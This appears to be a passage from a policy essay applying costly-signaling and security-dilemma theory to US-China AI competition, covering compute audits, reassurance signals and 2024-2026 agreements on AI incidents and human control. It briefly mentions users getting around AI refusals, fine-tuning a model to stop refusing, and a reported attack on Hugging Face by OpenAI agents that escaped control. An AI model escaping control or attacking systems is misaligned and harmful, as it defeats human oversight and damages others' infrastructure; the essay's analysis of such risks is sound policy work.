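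Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a less demanding approach, which is to limit how AI companies divide the computing they have. Companies would log every job, publish the totals every two weeks or so, and submit them to an outside auditor. In their illustration, the share of computing spent on making AI more capable falls from 66% to 20%, while the company uses 51% to serve customers. They admit that the basic method would not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but think extra checks could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all computing, a company with a million chips like those in the calculation above could leave 60,000 unaccounted for, enough to perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. The method could therefore show that a company had slowed down overall, but it could not rule out a secret training run. Auditors would also have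 to separate work on capability from work on safety, which often look alike.

McCandlish argues that rules should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. Tests of ability measure the danger more directly, but inspectors would have to confirm that they were testing the model in use and not a weakened copy. They also could not test a model they did not know about. Testing can also expose secrets, since a thorough test of a hacking model would show a rival which attacks the model could carry out.

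Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested basing limits partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its later training. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model skills such as writing code. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in ability.

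Better algorithms also weaken Coe and Vaynman's claim that perfect monitoring makes trust unnecessary. They argue that a state with perfect monitoring is no worse off under an agreement than without one, even if its rival could arm quickly, because it would see the arming at once and could respond as it would have anyway. But suppose China and the United States both stop large training runs, and one secretly improves its algorithms during the pause. Even if inspectors could see every chip, that country could be far ahead when the agreement ended.

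### The danger of not knowing

Knowing more about a rival's progress could be useful even if neither country accepts a limit. Sarah Kreps's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues treats uncertainty as the main danger, including uncertainty about what a rival can do, how it will react and where it draws its red lines. Her example is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI could be worse, because rivals cannot count progress hidden in code and data the way they can count missiles.

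Kreps proposes that governments track computing power, audit hardware and watch for the energy use that large training runs require. She does not expect them to open their laboratories completely. Developers could publish test results without revealing how their models work. She accepts that a country may put itself at a disadvantage if it becomes more open and its rival does not, so she wants openness to grow in small steps that each side can check. Later, AGI might help by simulating how each government would react in a crisis, provided leaders did not treat its forecasts as neutral truth.

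Kreps's argument that faster progress could be safer depends on how long the uncertain period would otherwise last. She assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage, in the same volume, predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and hurrying would shorten it only slightly while leaving less time for safety work.

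Kreps's case for openness is stronger than her case for speed, but openness also has risks. Energy use reveals the size of a training effort much better than the quality of its algorithms, so a government could feel well informed and still badly misjudge a rival's progress. Even accurate information may not calm a government, as the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggested. A government that learned it was a year behind, and believed the winner would dominate it, might be more tempted to attack than one that didn't know who was ahead.

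## How an AI power could show that it means no harm

To show that it means no harm, a government has to do something that a greedy one would not. Inspectors from a rival state can count its chips and test its models, but they cannot observe what it will want to do with them. They also learn little from its promises of good behavior, which political scientists call cheap talk, because a greedy government would make the same promises.

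### What makes a signal believable

A costly signal is an action that reveals a state's motives because a state with other motives would lose too much by taking it. It distinguishes security seekers from greedy states only if a security seeker gains more from its rival's trust than it loses by sending the signal, while a greedy state does not.

Suppose a state disbands the part of its army that could invade its neighbor. A greedy state and one that isn't greedy would value the neighbor's trust equally, but the greedy state loses more by disbanding those troops because it planned to use them.

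| | Security seeker | Greedy state |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the neighbor's trust | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of the signal | 3 | 8 |
| Net gain from sending it | 2 | −3 |

Only the security seeker will send this signal. In the earlier missile example, a state put the chance that its rival was greedy at 40% and armed. It would have held back if its estimate were below 25%. After this signal, the estimate would fall to zero. If a greedy state lost only 4 by sending the signal, both kinds of state would send it and the estimate would stay at 40%. If a security seeker lost 6, neither kind would send it. A signal that brings a large loss is therefore useless unless the greedy state loses more.

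### Finding a step of the right size

Kydd's (2000) central result in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* is that security seekers can reassure each other if they are more willing than greedy states to take risks for mutual cooperation.

Offensive realists doubt that usable signals exist. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) sets out their argument, of which Sebastian Rosato is a leading source. On this argument, when a state feels insecure, a gesture big enough to prove its good intentions would leave it too exposed, so even a state that only wants security will not make it. When exploiting others is hard, the gesture is safe, but a greedy state will also make it and wait for a better opportunity. In Rosato's view, states can almost never be confident about each other's intentions and have to prepare for the worst.

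The reply is that states can choose the size of the gesture. In Kydd's model, two states simultaneously choose whether to cooperate in each of two rounds, and the first round can matter less or more than the second. In Yoder and Haynes's version, a state gets −1 if its rival exploits it and 0 if both defect. A security seeker gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting its rival. For a greedy state, these two payoffs are swapped.

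Let t be the chance that the rival is a security seeker, and let a be the importance of the first meeting relative to the second. If a state defects in the first meeting, its rival will defect in the second. A greedy state will exploit its rival immediately, instead of pretending to be friendly, if

2a × t ≥ (a + 2) × t − a × (1 − t)

A security seeker will risk cooperating in the first meeting if

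(2a + 2) × t − a × (1 − t) ≥ a × t

The first condition simplifies to a ≥ 2t. If t is below 50%, the second simplifies to a ≤ 2t / (1 − 2t). A first step of any size between these limits shows which kind of state took it.

| Chance that the rival is a security seeker | Smallest step that a greedy state won't imitate | Largest step that a security seeker will risk |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
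| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The range never closes, so Kydd concluded in a later book that two security seekers can always find a suitable signal, however little they trust each other at first. But the range becomes so narrow that real governments cannot measure stakes precisely enough to stay within it. At 5%, a step worth 9% of the later bargain is too small and one worth 12% is too large.

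Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for small sums of money. The computer made each player a security seeker or a greedy state and told both players the odds that the other was a security seeker. As Kydd's theory implies, pairs of security seekers cooperated most often in the second round when the first round mattered moderately. Security seekers made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves when the first round mattered least and nearly 85% when it mattered most.

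The effect was weaker than the theory predicted. When each player had only a one-in-three chance of being a security seeker, pairs of security seekers failed to cooperate in the second round 60% to 80% of the time, even with moderate first-round stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a poor substitute for presidents, but Yoder and Haynes had deliberately chosen conditions that favored the theory. Rosato's argument therefore fails as a claim about what rational states must do, but it may still describe how frightened people behave.

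### Four kinds of cost

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signals. A leader sinks costs by doing something that is expensive right away, such as mobilizing troops. A leader ties his hands by doing something that will hurt him only if he later breaks his word, such as making a public promise that voters will hold him to. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but this creates a greater risk of war.

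Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, showed that two more kinds are possible.

| | The state pays whatever it does later | The cost depends on what the state does later |
|---|---|---|
| **Paid now** | Sunk costs, such as mobilizing troops | Reducible costs, such as building bomb shelters |
| **Paid later** | Installment costs, such as running a nuclear base abroad | Tied hands, such as a public promise |

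Bomb shelters are expensive, but they save lives if the state goes to war, which offsets some of the expense. Building them therefore makes a threat to fight more believable. Most real signals combine more than one kind of cost. For a nuclear base abroad, the state pays up front to build it and then keeps paying to run it. Quek estimates that running a nuclear base in a NATO country costs the United States about $260 million a year.

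In Quek's experiments, sunk costs, installment costs and tied hands made a signal more credible only when the costs were high. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. Fearon and Quek were mainly interested in threats, however. A state that wants to reassure its rival must instead arrange the costs so that it recovers them by behaving peacefully.

### What persuaded Americans about the Soviet Union

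The Cold War is a harder test than a laboratory experiment. Bowen's Boston College dissertation, *Getting Your Message Across* (2021), examined how American leaders judged nine Soviet attempts at reassurance. Bowen used archives to trace what the Soviet leaders intended and what the Americans concluded. He left out the Stalin years because historians still dispute Stalin's aims, and he chose signals costly enough that, according to the theory, they should have succeeded.

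| Type of signal | Americans judged it genuine | Americans did not |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control (tying hands) | SALT I, SALT II | Proposal of May 10, 1955 |
| Troop cuts (sinking costs) | 1960, 1988 | 1956 |
| Agreements to reduce tension | Helsinki Accords | Austrian State Treaty, Basic Principles Agreement |

All nine signals required sacrifice, so sacrifice alone cannot explain why the Americans believed only five. Bowen argues that the Americans looked at who would bear it. They were unconvinced if Soviet leaders could shift the sacrifice onto the population, but were more likely to think the leaders meant it if the leaders visibly risked their own positions, for example by angering the army or the party's hardliners.

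Mikhail Gorbachev took such a risk at the United Nations in December 1988, when he announced that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. The Soviet military and much of the Politburo opposed unilateral cuts, and Gorbachev had persuaded them to accept his plan partly by leaving out the numbers. The size of the cut also astonished American intelligence. Douglas MacEachin of the CIA told senators that his office had struggled to get others to consider the possibility of a cut of even 50,000 or 60,000.

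The outgoing president, Ronald Reagan, believed that Gorbachev was sincere. President-elect George H. W. Bush and his national security adviser, Brent Scowcroft, accepted that the signal was genuine but still distrusted the Soviet Union. They feared that hardliners would overthrow Gorbachev and reverse his policies. In January 1989 Scowcroft said publicly that Gorbachev was using a peace offensive to make trouble in the Western alliance. A presidential directive that September called for changes to the Soviet armed forces that Moscow could reverse "only at great cost". Bush's trust grew as he came to know Gorbachev and as Soviet proposals in arms talks became more serious.

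A leader who takes a political risk to send a signal may look insincere if the risk is too small and likely to lose power if it is too large. A leader who already seems desperate is no more convincing. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles often dismissed Soviet offers in the 1950s because he thought weakness had forced Moscow to make them.

Bowen's explanation does not fit every case. The Nixon administration almost completely ignored the Basic Principles Agreement of 1972, although Soviet leaders had taken political risks for it. Because Bowen judged all nine signals to be genuine, the cases show how often Americans wrongly rejected an honest signal, but not how often they would have believed a dishonest one. In every case a democracy was judging an autocracy, and Chinese leaders interpreting a dispute between the White House and Congress might look for different evidence.

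The historical record gives little reason to hope that one bold gesture would calm an AI race. Even after Gorbachev had signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles and begun withdrawing from Afghanistan, the Americans wanted more.

### Why AI makes reassurance harder

In 2023 Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied the idea of costly signals to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a study for Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that drew on Quek's four kinds of cost. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) take up a more extreme problem. They ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would let it impose its will on them. They doubt such an advantage is likely, but fear that a rival that expected the United States to gain one might start a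 preventive war.

Patell and Guest argue that concessions to a rival are meant to protect the United States, because a war with another great power would be terrible even if the United States won. Some Americans would object to making concessions, but the United States would give up only the option of destroying its rivals as independent states.

One difficulty is what they call the power shift problem. In the example above, a greedy state would gain 5 from being trusted but lose 8 by sending the signal, so it didn't send it. Now suppose that its rival's trust would let it reach a decisive strategic advantage without anyone attacking it first, so that trust is worth 50. It would then gain 42 overall by sending the signal, so it imitates the security seeker. To separate the two, a signal would have to make the greedy state lose more than 50 and the security seeker less than 5. Troop cuts are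 unlikely to produce such a gap. The greedy state's loss may also shrink as its gain from trust grows, since a penalty that would hurt a country today could be trivial once AI had made it much richer.

The other difficulty, the type shift problem, is that a state's motives can change. A new president may take office, or the old one may become more ambitious once dominance is within reach. Patell and Guest show that a rival will refrain from preventive war only if

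p ≤ c / V

Here p is the chance that the state will be greedy when it gains its advantage, c is the rival's loss from the war, and V is its loss from being dominated. If the rival would lose 20 from the war and 100 from domination, it can tolerate a 20% chance. Suppose the rival is certain that the present American government is a security seeker, but thinks each of the next two presidential elections has a 12% chance of bringing a greedy one to power. The chance that at least one does is about 23%, which is more than the rival can tolerate. A signal about one leader's character cannot remove this worry, which Bush and Scowcroft also had about Gorbachev's successors.

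Sunk costs cannot solve either problem. If the signal is to spend 4, a security seeker gains 1 from sending it and a greedy state gains 46. Raising the amount to 6 makes this worse, because the security seeker no longer sends the signal and the greedy state still gains 44. Installment costs fail for the same reason, since the state bears them however it uses its power. This applies to pure expenses, such as burning money, but not to Gorbachev's troop cuts, which also made it harder to invade Western Europe and so would have been a much greater sacrifice for a government planning an invasion.

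Tying hands is better in principle because a state is penalized only if it breaks its promise. However, American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments usually punish a dishonest state by refusing to deal with it later, but a state that dominated them all might not care.

Reducible costs are more promising. Suppose the United States hands over assets worth 60 and gets them back if it leaves its rivals alone. A security seeker would lose nothing. A greedy state that seized a prize worth 50 would forfeit the 60, leaving it 10 worse off than if it had left its rivals alone.

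Patell and Guest's calculations show that a deposit usually works without revealing a state's motives. Greedy and non-greedy states both make the deposit and behave, so the rival still does not know which kind it faces. It does not need to know as long as the deposit is worth more than domination. A large enough deposit also helps if a greedy government is elected later, because that government would lose the same assets if it misbehaved. The difficulty is finding something valuable enough to deposit.

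### Making domination impossible

A state could go further and remove its own ability to dominate others. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. One version would keep dangerous abilities, such as designing radically new weapons, out of the country's AI. Another would leave the abilities in place but make the AI refuse to use them against other countries, even on its own government's orders. If rivals could be sure the guarantee worked, they would have no reason to care about American intentions.

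Developers cannot yet make AI reliably refuse particular requests, and users often find ways around the restrictions. Even if developers could, a rival would need proof that the known systems were harmless and that no powerful secret ones existed. It would also need to know that nobody had altered the systems since the last check, because anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train it to stop refusing.

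The guarantee would also have to cover what the AI invents. A system that refused to design weapons might still make a discovery in physics or biology that human engineers could turn into a weapon. Blocking all such research would sacrifice much of the AI's benefit. Finally, AI helps build better AI, so each system would have to refuse to help create a successor that lacked the guarantee.

A guarantee that nobody could remove would take away some of people's ability to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, an ability that safety researchers want people to have. A government could also use the same technique to make its own bad principles permanent.

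Patell and Guest discuss a narrower guarantee built into weapons. Some weapons might fire only after an enemy had attacked, but the state that owned them could try to fake an attack to trigger them, and its enemy could try to hide a real one from them. A missile that disabled itself on entering a particular country's airspace would only have to detect its own location, which is easier than detecting an attack. Even this would reassure nobody if the state also kept many ordinary missiles.

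### Judging the possible signals

The easiest signal would be to write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents in which developers describe how their AI should behave. The United States has already promised to respect sovereignty in the UN Charter, so it would only be asking its AI to keep an existing promise. Patell and Guest think this could be a useful sign of intent even if officials could get around it. By itself the signal would be weak, because a government can have one model for the public and another for its armed forces. The Pentagon has already sought a model that rarely refuses, and a Chinese official who knew this would want to see the military version.

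Institutional checks would make it harder for one leader to abandon restraint. The president could give important posts to people known for caution about using force, but laws last longer, since appointees may leave or change their minds. The defense secretary can currently limit reports on certain highly secret weapons programs to a few members of Congress, and Patell and Guest suggest ending this exception for weapons derived from AI. Congress could also require the president to consult it before attacking another state, and tighten the rules that let presidents delay telling it about covert operations.

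The wording of such laws would matter. One failed bill from 2014 covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and was expected to last more than a week. A sudden attack by AI-controlled weapons might have met neither condition. Presidents have also interpreted existing limits loosely, ordering air strikes on Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018 without first getting Congress's approval.

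Bowen's findings suggest that a public fight over war powers could help a rival judge American intentions. A president who gave up some control over the use of force, against the wishes of his own officials, would be taking the sort of domestic risk that Americans looked for in Soviet leaders. The law would also bind his successors, but only until Congress changed it, so it could not protect a rival from a Congress that favored domination.

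Assets in escrow, which an independent third party holds until both sides have met their obligations, would be a form of reducible cost. Money is a poor choice because if AI made the country ten times richer, losing a deposit of 60 might feel like losing 6. The country could also wait until it got the money back and attack the next day.

Patell and Guest therefore suggest using AI chips as the deposit. The United States could keep a large number of them in a country it did not control and use them over the internet, so the deposit could stay there indefinitely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Chips are also attractive because a state may need them to keep its advantage. But the deposit would have to be a large share of US computing power, and a dominant state might seize the chips as it attacked. The United States would also have to trust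 the host not to steal its models or take the chips on a false pretext. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to agree to anything like this today.

Accepting inspection looks more practical. A security seeker that lets inspectors in may lose some secrets, but a greedy state with a hidden AI project would lose the project as well. Because the greedy state has more to lose, a state's willingness to accept inspection is evidence that it means no harm. This evidence is weaker at an early stage, when a greedy state with nothing to hide yet can accept the inspectors and expel them later, though expelling them would give the rival some warning.

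### Protection and vulnerability

A state could also reassure its rival by leaving itself open to attack. In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller considers deliberately leaving American AI data centers vulnerable so that China could damage them if the United States misused its lead. Nuclear deterrence depends on a similar vulnerability, although the superpowers accepted it mostly because missile defense was difficult.

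The American AI industry would be hard to expose in this way because it is large, has many duplicate facilities, and belongs mostly to private companies that would not want to be held hostage. The rival must also believe that it could do enough damage to deter bad behavior. A few nuclear warheads can destroy several cities, but losing a few data centers might be only a setback. The power shift problem applies here too, because an AI that was about to give its owner dominance might also help protect its data centers.

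Mueller points out that this kind of reassurance conflicts with protection. A government that fears a preventive attack will want to harden its data centers, hide some of them and build spares. Each step makes an attack less likely to succeed, but also takes away the rival's means of punishing the government later. Suppose China could disable 60% of American AI computing power, and new defenses cut this to 10%. China would be less tempted to attack, but if it had been relying on the threat of attack for its safety, it would now have more reason to fear American dominance.

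Protection and reassurance do not always conflict. The ability to identify who carried out a covert attack helps deter such attacks without threatening anyone. Spare power lines and backup copies of models make the industry more resilient and give the armed forces little new ability to attack, although they would make the data centers less useful as hostages. A government that wanted to rely mainly on protection could choose such measures and try to reassure its rival by other means, such as inspection or shared research.

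Mueller also warns that reputations change slowly. A rival that already expects the worst can usually find some action that confirms its view, and it will give actions more weight than words. Racing as fast as possible would therefore undercut American promises of restraint, but slowing down would not necessarily win much trust. Rewards for good behavior, such as access to technology, work best when they last only as long as the behavior does.

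An AI power would also have to reassure rivals about its companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated the achievements of Google DeepMind, a corporate laboratory, as evidence of American state power. A promise from the Pentagon might not satisfy such analysts if they believed a company could build the decisive system first and then hand it to the government.

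### A rival that is not sure what to expect

Most of these difficulties are worst when the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Patell and Guest argue that real governments will be much less sure. They may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is about to gain it, or that the United States would use it to destroy them. A rival with all three doubts needs less reassurance.

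Suppose China thinks there is an 80% chance that AI can bring such an advantage, a 70% chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 50% chance that, having got it, the United States would use it to dominate China. The combined chance of domination is 28%. With the costs used above, China would attack if that chance were over 20%. American signals could prevent an attack without proving good intentions beyond doubt. If they lowered the last estimate from 50% to 30%, the combined chance would fall to about 17%, and China would hold back.

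A rival that expects to catch up may need reassurance only until it does. Since the best Chinese models are now only months behind the best American ones, that period could be short, unless AI begins to speed up AI research and the gap widens.

A signal can also backfire by making the danger seem more real. If the Pentagon announced strict rules for weapons designed by superhuman AI, Chinese officials might conclude that it expected to have such weapons soon. Suppose the signal lowered their estimate of American hostility to 30%, as before, but raised each of the other two estimates to 90%. The combined chance would be about 24%, and China would attack after all. Patell and Guest think the benefits of such rules probably outweigh this risk, because the rules would be only weak evidence of a coming breakthrough. The risk would be smaller if governments adopted the rules early, as routine policy,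 rather than during a crisis.

The 20% limit also assumes that China would lose a lot by attacking. It certainly would in a full-scale war between nuclear powers, but Mueller notes that a state might instead try sabotage or a cyberattack that it could deny. If China lost only 2 from such an attack and the attack was sure to work, any chance of domination above 2% would justify it. The modest signals that might prevent a war would then be too weak to prevent sabotage, and the United States would have to rely more on protecting its laboratories and on being able to prove who had attacked them.

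## What the United States and China have agreed on AI since 2024

Since 2024 the American and Chinese governments have reached a handful of agreements on AI, which can be used to test the theory. If Jervis and Glaser are right, the two governments should agree most easily where a state would lose little if the other cheated, where both face the same danger, and where each can see whether the other is complying. They should fail to agree on limits to AI capability, because a state that stopped while its rival secretly continued could fall dangerously behind. They should therefore find it much easier to agree to report accidents than to cap training.

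The test cannot distinguish between defensive and offensive realism, because both theories predict agreements in which neither side gives up much. Even a state that wanted to dominate its rival would have no reason to refuse a promise that required no sacrifice.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. On November 16, 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru. According to the White House, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Beijing's account included the same point.

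The two leaders arranged no inspections, and neither government can see how the other's launch system works. They could still agree to keep the launch decision under human control because each has its own reasons to do so. If an AI launched missiles by mistake, the country using it would suffer the retaliation, whether or not its rival had also automated. In Jervis's terms, holding back alone (CD) is better than both sides automating (DD), so a state should hold back even if it is sure that its rival won't.

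The promise would be a greater sacrifice for a government that feared a surprise attack could kill its leaders before they gave an order. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic launch system, Perimeter, for that reason. But the United States, Britain and France had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear launches, so Washington gave up nothing new in the Lima statement. A greedy government could have signed it as readily as a security seeker.

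### The incident channel

President Trump visited Beijing from May 13 to 15, 2026. The White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit that the two countries should build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, credited the meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for dialogue and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum of specialists published by DigiChina at Stanford University, was less confident about the newly announced channels.

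On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. The same article reports that the talks did not cover chip export controls. China's Commerce Ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Officials had already met in Geneva, but outside those consultations and under different leaders. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks, led the new dialogue, according to 每日经济新闻's *商务部：在中美经贸磋商机制下，双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026).

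Xi visited Washington from September 23 to 25, and each government then published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese wording, and Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American wording.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| **Name of the dialogue** | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
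| **Purpose** | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| **Next exchange** | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| **New channel** | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", a term Trump dislikes because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. Beijing kept the usual term. The two governments probably mean the same thing, since Trump wants American documents to use "super intelligence" for AI in general. The difference could matter if officials took the American phrase literally, because an accident with one of today's hacking agents might not count as involving superintelligence.

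The United States and China have not explained what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear how serious an incident would have to be before the two sides contacted each other, or what they would say. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had publicly named the people who would staff the channel or explained what would follow an alert.

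In an interview reported in 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent listed runaway AI agents and non-state actors among the main risks. He also discussed an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools, by OpenAI agents that had escaped control, and held OpenAI's managers responsible. If American agents attacked a Chinese network in the same way, Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing that the attack was an accident and not an American operation.

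A government loses little if its rival abuses such a channel. If the rival conceals an accident, the government knows no less than it would without the channel. The rival could cheat more seriously by attacking on purpose and reporting an accident, but the victim could still see the damage and need not believe the report. Each government can also partly check the other's compliance, because if it traced an unreported intrusion to the other country's laboratory, it would know that the rival had broken the agreement.

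The agreement to set up the channel is therefore weak evidence of either country's motives, but use of the channel could be stronger evidence. Suppose a government puts the chance that its rival is greedy at 40%. If 95% of security seekers and 90% of greedy states would agree to a channel, the agreement lowers that estimate only to 39%. Suppose the rival then has an embarrassing accident in a military laboratory, which 70% of security seekers would report promptly but only 30% of greedy states would. A prompt report would lower the estimate to about 21%, low enough to make restraint the safer choice in the earlier missile example.

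The Chinese list also included a plan for the two armed forces to sign a memorandum on crisis communication. The Beijing analyst Wang Zichen, quoted in Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), saw such working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability outlast the two leaders' personal friendship. This fits Glaser's view that institutions can be useful to states that do not trust each other. So far, though, the two governments have mostly announced these institutions without describing how they will work.

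### What happened in Shenzhen

The next meeting between Trump and Xi was in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Nine days earlier, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the AI dialogue there to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command.

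The public accounts of the meeting differ. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it mentions no agreement on military use. Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favored at least minimum guardrails but had not defined them, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The next day, Bessent was more specific, telling CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

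It is unclear whether the planned dialogue session took place. Yonhap had thought "the next exchange" probably meant the leaders' meeting. If so, the exchange happened on November 19 and produced Trump's undefined guardrails and the military agreement that Bessent described. But Bessent had led his audience to expect an exchange on testing, and the published accounts of Shenzhen contain no results on testing. Five days after the summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for November.

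Bessent also described the military agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not act alone in "major military actions". A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would break the first rule but probably not the second. An officer could satisfy either rule by approving hundreds of AI-selected targets without checking any of them.

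The broad rule would also put a state at a much greater military disadvantage than the narrow one. If an automated weapon needs two seconds to choose a target and fire, while human approval takes thirty, a state that applied the broad rule in battle could come under fire fifteen times before it fired once. Under the narrow rule, a human would have to approve the start of a major operation, which takes days or weeks to plan, so waiting for approval would put the state at almost no disadvantage. Jervis's argument about exploitation suggests that the two governments would find the narrow version much easier to accept.

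### Cost and verification

| Agreement | Loss if the rival cheats | Whether a government can check | What it reveals about motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear weapons use, 2024 | Very small | No | Almost nothing |
| AI dialogue, September 2026 | Very small | Yes, since the rival either attends or does not | Almost nothing |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Small | Partly, if an unreported incident comes to light | Little until someone uses it |
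| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Small for major operations, large in fast combat | No | Little, especially while only Washington has described it |

As predicted, all four agreements require little sacrifice from either country, at least if the last one is read narrowly. None limits how capable either country's AI may become. The agreement that fits the prediction least well is also the one in which cheating could matter most.

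The prediction about visible compliance fits the record less well, because two of the four agreements concern decisions inside armed forces that outsiders cannot observe. Defensive realists can reasonably answer that a state does not need to check whether its rival keeps a promise if a violation would do little harm. But then the record cannot show whether good inspections would make a limit that required a large sacrifice acceptable, and the two governments have not publicly tried to negotiate one.

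### Competition in the same months

American officials kept tightening chip controls while they negotiated. On November 16 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a license. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chips, and guessed that Chinese chipmaking was many years behind.

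Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the two leaders were friendly in public but had not resolved their disputes over AI chips. A week before the summit, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), an editorial in the state-owned China Daily (中国日报), accused Washington of contradicting itself by calling for cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. The two policies are compatible in Glaser's theory, because a state can compete over capability and still want warning of accidents. But the editorial shows how export controls can undercut American reassurances. A Chinese official who saw new restrictions three days before a friendly summit could reasonably give the restrictions more weight than the summit.

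The other large dispute concerns distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists a memo by the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, among the hostile American moves around the May summit. In it, Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI. On September 8, about two weeks before Xi's visit, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies by name, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

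Distillation is hard to distinguish from ordinary business because a company that sends an American model millions of questions may be copying it or just using it heavily. The dispute also complicates American fears of being exploited. One unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had caught up. If that is right, an American pause would be less risky because it would also slow Chinese developers, who would have no better American models to copy. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said distillation was only one of several factors. If they are right, a pause would be riskier for the United States.

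Trump has been reluctant to accept any limits on AI. In September, just after agreeing to the alert system, he said he wanted to preserve American leadership and so did not want to add guardrails. In Shenzhen he opposed global rules that might hold AI back, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Kratsios took a similar position to Trump's after the September summit, supporting dialogue but insisting that it must not "drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

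The theory predicts these positions on capability limits, but they are weak evidence for it. A president who opposed all regulation would reject such limits even if inspectors could verify compliance perfectly. Xi's more cooperative language is also weak evidence, because calling for coordination commits China to nothing and the country that is behind has more to gain from slowing the leader.

### Other explanations

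Bessent has argued that the talks were possible because the United States was ahead in AI. The model by Roussel and colleagues gives this some support, because in the model a state with a commanding lead can risk pausing. But the United States has not paused, and a lead of a few months is hardly commanding. The United States was also ahead in October 2025, when Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and announced no incident channel, so its lead alone cannot explain why the channel came eleven months later. By then, AI had become much better at hacking, which gave both governments more reason to worry about accidents.

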